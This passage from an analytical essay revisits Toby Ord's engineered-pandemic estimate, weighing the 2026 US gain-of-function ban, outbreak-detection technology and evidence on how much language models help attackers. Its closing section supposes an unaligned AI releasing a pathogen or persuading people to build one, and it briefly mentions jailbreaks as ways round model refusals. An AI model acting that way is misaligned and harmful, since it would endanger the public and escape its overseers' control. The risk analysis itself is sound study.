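But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the advisory group says it never received much of the information it needed to assess a laboratory leak. It says the origin will remain inconclusive until more data appear. Some US intelligence agencies favour an accidental leak, with low to moderate confidence. The Trump administration treats the matter as settled, and the White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) calls a leak the true origin of COVID-19.

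Whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory matters less to the 1 in 30 estimate than the debate might suggest. If researchers had collected a bat virus and it had escaped unaltered, the pandemic would still count as natural. If they had altered it, the pandemic would show that research accidents can kill millions. Smaller escapes, including one of the SARS virus from a Beijing institute in 2004, had already shown that laboratories leak. None of this shows that an accident could destroy humanity's long-term potential.

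Ord's statements about such accidents are hard to reconcile. In March 2020 he told Wiblin and colleagues that not much of the risk came from gain-of-function research, but in 2024 he described it as "one of the sources of extreme pandemics that I was most concerned about" when writing the book. The most likely explanation is that an extreme pandemic is not necessarily an existential catastrophe. Ord warns in the book that even top-security laboratories are not safe enough for pathogens that could be as bad as the 1918 flu or worse, so he could have worried a great deal about accidents while expecting almost none of them to end civilisation.

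However, Ord opened the 2024 talk by saying it would focus on existential risk, so his audience would naturally have taken the remark to be about that. Gain-of-function research could also add to existential risk indirectly, if its published results helped someone else build a weapon. That would make the two statements easier to reconcile, but he doesn't make this argument in either place.

He also complained that this research was continuing much as before. That has changed in the United States. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the agency's notices of May and June 2025 on suspending or ending dangerous research of this kind. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) banned federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, among other outcomes, if the consequences for society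 could be serious. The ban covers creating mirror organisms. An independent body will review borderline proposals, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to send research institutions their guidance, and they have until mid-January 2027 to put the terms into grants and contracts. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the new system is running. The policy doesn't ban privately funded work or most research done purely on computers. Banning privately funded work would need further legislation.

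*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that the American Society for Microbiology objects to the ban. The society says the banned categories of research are so broad that losing them would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Even if the society is wrong, the ban should have little effect on Ord's estimate. It makes accidents in American laboratories less likely, but he expects most of the danger to come from weapons programmes and small groups, which the ban doesn't reach because they don't apply for federal grants.

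### Detecting outbreaks and cleaning the air

Two kinds of protective technology made Ord more hopeful. One is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with databases of known organisms, so a laboratory can find a pathogen without knowing what to look for. Ord believes that if China had had this technology in 2019, doctors would have recognized a new relative of SARS and the authorities would probably have acted quickly. Laboratories could also sequence waste water or material from airport air conditioners and look for an unfamiliar sequence that was becoming exponentially more common, perhaps before anyone had symptoms.

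If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak when it is a tenth of the size gives about ten more days to respond. That could be enough to contain a local outbreak, but it is a small part of the year that a vaccine might take.

The other technology is cleaner indoor air. Epidemiologists had underestimated how far diseases spread through the air, and Ord was struck by how rarely people caught COVID-19 on aircraft, which have powerful filters. Offices and schools could install similar systems, or use a newer band of ultraviolet light that may kill germs without harming skin or eyes. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, cleaner air that prevented half of those infections would cut the number to 1.5. The outbreak would still grow, but much more slowly, and other measures would need to prevent fewer infections to stop it.

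Both technologies work against many pathogens, including engineered ones, and require little effort from the public. They would also reduce ordinary colds and flu, which gives governments a reason to pay for them even if no catastrophe comes. Ord adds that research on them helps defenders without helping attackers. But in 2024 he still described most of these uses as possibilities. The technologies lower the risk only if people install them, and his account of spending since COVID-19 gives little reason to expect that soon.

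### Ord's verdict

Ord saw "lots of changes, but no clear direction for the overall risk" from pandemics. The changes he considered included COVID-19, the protective technologies and the effect of AI on biology. He repeated the 1 in 30 estimate and gave no new figure, explaining that he had rounded his estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had changed by that much.

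Ord rounds so coarsely that the risk could have changed a good deal without changing his estimate. If his steps for the larger risks are 1 in 10, 1 in 30 and 1 in 100, he would still write 1 in 30 for any risk between about 1 in 17 and 1 in 55.

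## AI-assisted biological misuse and what it does to the estimate

When Ord made his 1 in 30 estimate, he already assumed that advanced biology would spread from a few experts to many other people. In his 2024 talk, he said he thought language models make it easier for people with bad intentions to learn how to engineer and release a pathogen. But he said this "isn't a qualitative change in the risk of engineered pandemics", because it speeds up a process already under way. He expects future models to increase the risk from bioterrorism unless developers remove these abilities.

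If dangerous skills would have spread anyway, AI adds to the risk mainly by spreading them sooner, which lengthens the period of danger. Suppose these skills would have been widespread for only the last 50 of Ord's hundred years, and AI brings this forward by ten. The period of danger grows by a fifth, which would raise 1 in 30 to about 1 in 25. That change is too small to alter Ord's rounded figure.

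Biologists knew the structures of about 50,000 proteins when Ord wrote *The Precipice*, and the AI system AlphaFold has since added 200 million. Ord sees no direct existential risk in that, but he worries that such rapid progress could create new dangers faster than people can respond.

### More attackers or worse pathogens

AI could help more people do what experts can already do, or it could help someone make a pathogen worse than anyone can make today. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes a similar distinction between the danger from language models that help with information and planning and the danger from specialised biological tools that help create new agents. It describes the research on both as nascent and often speculative.

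Deadlier pathogens matter more for existential catastrophe than wider access to known ones. If a million more people could recreate the 1918 flu, there would probably be more pandemics, perhaps several at once, but each would leave most of humanity alive. Fodor doubts that a pathogen capable of causing extinction is possible. Wider access to known pathogens would not address that doubt, but an AI system that helped design something far deadlier would.

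The number of capable people still matters because, once a pathogen that could end civilisation exists, the danger depends on how many people can copy it. Most of the public evidence is about these people, and particularly about "uplift", which is how much using AI increases someone's ability to complete a harmful task.

### Virology tests and expert forecasts

The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. Virologists developed and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest flagship model scored about 61% on the test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The model beat the previous version by roughly three percentage points but did worse than it on two other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no large jump in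 capability. The scores leave out questions the model refused to answer, so they measure the model's knowledge and not what the public can get from it.

Other companies' models do just as well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 models on a related test about human pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential as weapons. All 13 scored between 48% and 61%, compared with 31% for the experts.

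Inferring the danger from such scores requires judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median specialist said 0.3%, but 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected a model to do this only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

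A survey taken after o3 passed the threshold suggests that experts didn't raise their estimate fivefold to 1.5% a year. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists a similar question about 2028. The median was again 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. These were different people from those in the first survey, and some may not have known about o3. The specialists in the first survey had probably treated the test as a sign of practical ability, but the models passed it before they had much of that ability. Answers to the second survey varied widely, with a quarter at or below 0.005% and a quarter at or above 1%.

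In the first survey, the median specialist put the risk at 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. That fell to 0.4% if the law required DNA companies to screen their customers and orders and AI developers kept their best models closed and protected them against "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. The lower figure is still hypothetical. In September 2026 the physician Céline Gounder complained that AI companies act voluntarily and that there are no legal guardrails against misuse (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*).

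### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal experience worked without guidance in a Massachusetts laboratory over 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks represented the stages of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. A random 77 of them could use language models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The researchers switched off the models' safety filters.

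Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, and the AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A modest benefit is quite possible, but a very large one is unlikely for those models and users.

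The AI group could use o3, which had matched the top virologists on the written test. Weaker models therefore can't explain the gap between the test and the laboratory, so it must come from the difference between answering questions and helping a beginner. An expert who writes a test question already knows which details matter, while a beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because much of the work is easier to learn by watching.

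These results are hard to apply to an attack in 2026. The models are more than a year out of date, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings as a worst-case estimate. The participants were also beginners, whereas a trained biologist would be better at spotting a model's mistakes. But the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, advantages that real attackers would not have.

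The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed had expected AI to help much more. Their median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would finish, and the virologists predicted 40%. Among the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, the median risk of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They didn't expect much from newer models, predicting a success rate of 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%.

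### A model of lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the risk in stages: how many people have relevant training, how many of them could make a virus, how many would be stopped, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people it would kill. The model covers only individuals and very small groups.

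He estimates a 0.15% chance a year of such an epidemic without further help from AI. That rises to 1.0% if AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps attackers with their plans, and no new safeguards are added. His 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. Eleven outside reviewers gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% and 0.6%. The trial provides no evidence that models from mid-2025 could increase graduates' abilities that much.

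In Righetti's model, AI increases the number of people who could engineer a virus elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, but increases the risk only sevenfold, partly because he assumes people with doctorates in laboratory biology are several times more likely to try than other graduates. That assumption conflicts with Wiblin's suggestion, which Ord accepted, that scientific careers filter out unstable people. If Righetti is right, adding less qualified people to the pool is less dangerous than Ord's argument implies.

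Righetti expects an epidemic of this kind to kill about 2.5 million people, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. Even the top of that range is less than half the death toll of COVID-19. When he also assumes that AI or other tools help attackers find viruses capable of causing an epidemic, expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 50,000 a year, which is a large increase but still far short of the end of civilisation.

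The survey, the trial and the model don't provide independent support for one another. Righetti helped write all three, including the survey's full report, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), and he used forecasting data in his model.

### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds that roughly match the distinction between more attackers and worse pathogens. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a novel one. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

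Anthropic had found the CB-2 judgement much less clear for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models, and thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The judgements may not all be based on the same standard, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to the novel-weapons threshold in August.

In November the company again decided that its new model, Mythos 5.2, was below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence. In one exercise, teams used the model to work on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no team has yet scored above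 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how novel its ideas were. The model evidently saves skilled people a great deal of time but does not supply the judgement they lack.

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees with the decision but wants to know what result would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that these methods would detect a sudden improvement in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the company depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. This dependence is a weakness when new versions appear two months apart.

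OpenAI rates its models on a different scale, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities. The company placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes one of OpenAI's newer tests, which measures whether a model can invent methods in computational biology. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could lead to threats that are hard to anticipate. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra could rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, sometimes with better results than the originals. The distinction between chatbots and specialised biological tools is therefore less useful than it was in 2024.

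States and trained scientists are the people most likely to benefit from such abilities. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which warns that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats" and that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Gounder counts five cases. Research of this kind often has legitimate uses, so the cases don't establish that anyone was building a weapon, but they show why a trial with beginners can't settle how much AI adds to the risk.

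### From epidemics to existential catastrophe

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about one in 80,000 people worldwide. COVID-19 killed roughly 250 times as many. To compare the surveys with Ord's estimate, we would need to know what share of such epidemics would destroy humanity's long-term potential.

Suppose the yearly chance of an epidemic, *r*, stays constant for a century and a share *s* of these epidemics end in existential catastrophe. To match Ord's 1 in 30, *rs* must be about 0.034% a year.

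| Yearly chance of an epidemic | Where the figure comes from | Share that must be existential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Median forecast after the laboratory trial | 17% |
| 0.3% | Median specialist in the first survey | 11% |
| 0.4% | Same survey, widespread ability to make influenza, with safeguards | 8.5% |
| 1.5% | Same survey, if AI matches the top virologists | 2.3% |

Neither the surveys nor the trial measured the share of epidemics that would end in existential catastrophe. At 0.3% a year, that share would have to be one in nine to produce Ord's 1 in 30, which seems high for a category that includes events far smaller than COVID-19. Still, participants in the 2008 Oxford survey considered extinction a fifteenth as likely as a million deaths, so some informed people have guessed shares of several per cent.

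A rise to 1.5% a year wouldn't necessarily make Ord's estimate more plausible, even though the estimate would then require only 2% of epidemics to end civilisation. The extra epidemics would come mainly from less skilled people making known pathogens, so the share that ended civilisation would fall. The risk over a century would be about 16% if that share somehow stayed at 11%, but it would remain at 1 in 30 if none of the extra epidemics could end civilisation. An AI system that helped experts design a much worse pathogen could raise the existential risk while barely changing the number of epidemics.

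Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases as human-caused, so an unaltered natural virus that escaped from a laboratory would count in their survey but not in Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics. Both surveys also asked only about 2028, while Ord's estimate covers a century.

### Pandemic risk or AI risk

Ord's table has one row for engineered pandemics and another for unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours. In the 2024 talk, he discussed terrorists using language models as part of the risk from pandemics, before turning to AI as a separate risk. This suggests counting a pandemic in the pandemic row if a person used AI to cause it, and in the AI row if an unaligned AI released the pathogen to get rid of people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* also treats misalignment separately from weapons development.

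Some cases don't fit neatly into either row. An unaligned AI might persuade people to build a pathogen for it, or a terrorist might give an AI agent a limited task and lose control of it. Either catastrophe would require both a dangerous pathogen and an AI that nobody can control.

Adding the rows together can count the overlap twice. If a fifth of Ord's 10% risk from AI involves engineered pathogens, also counting those scenarios as pandemics would raise the pandemic row from 3.3% to 5.3% and overstate the total by up to two percentage points. AI-caused pandemics could also go uncounted if biosecurity specialists and AI researchers each leave them to the other. Someone deciding how much to spend on vaccines or cleaner air should count these scenarios whichever row they belong to, because the same defences could help against a pathogen released by a person or by an AI.
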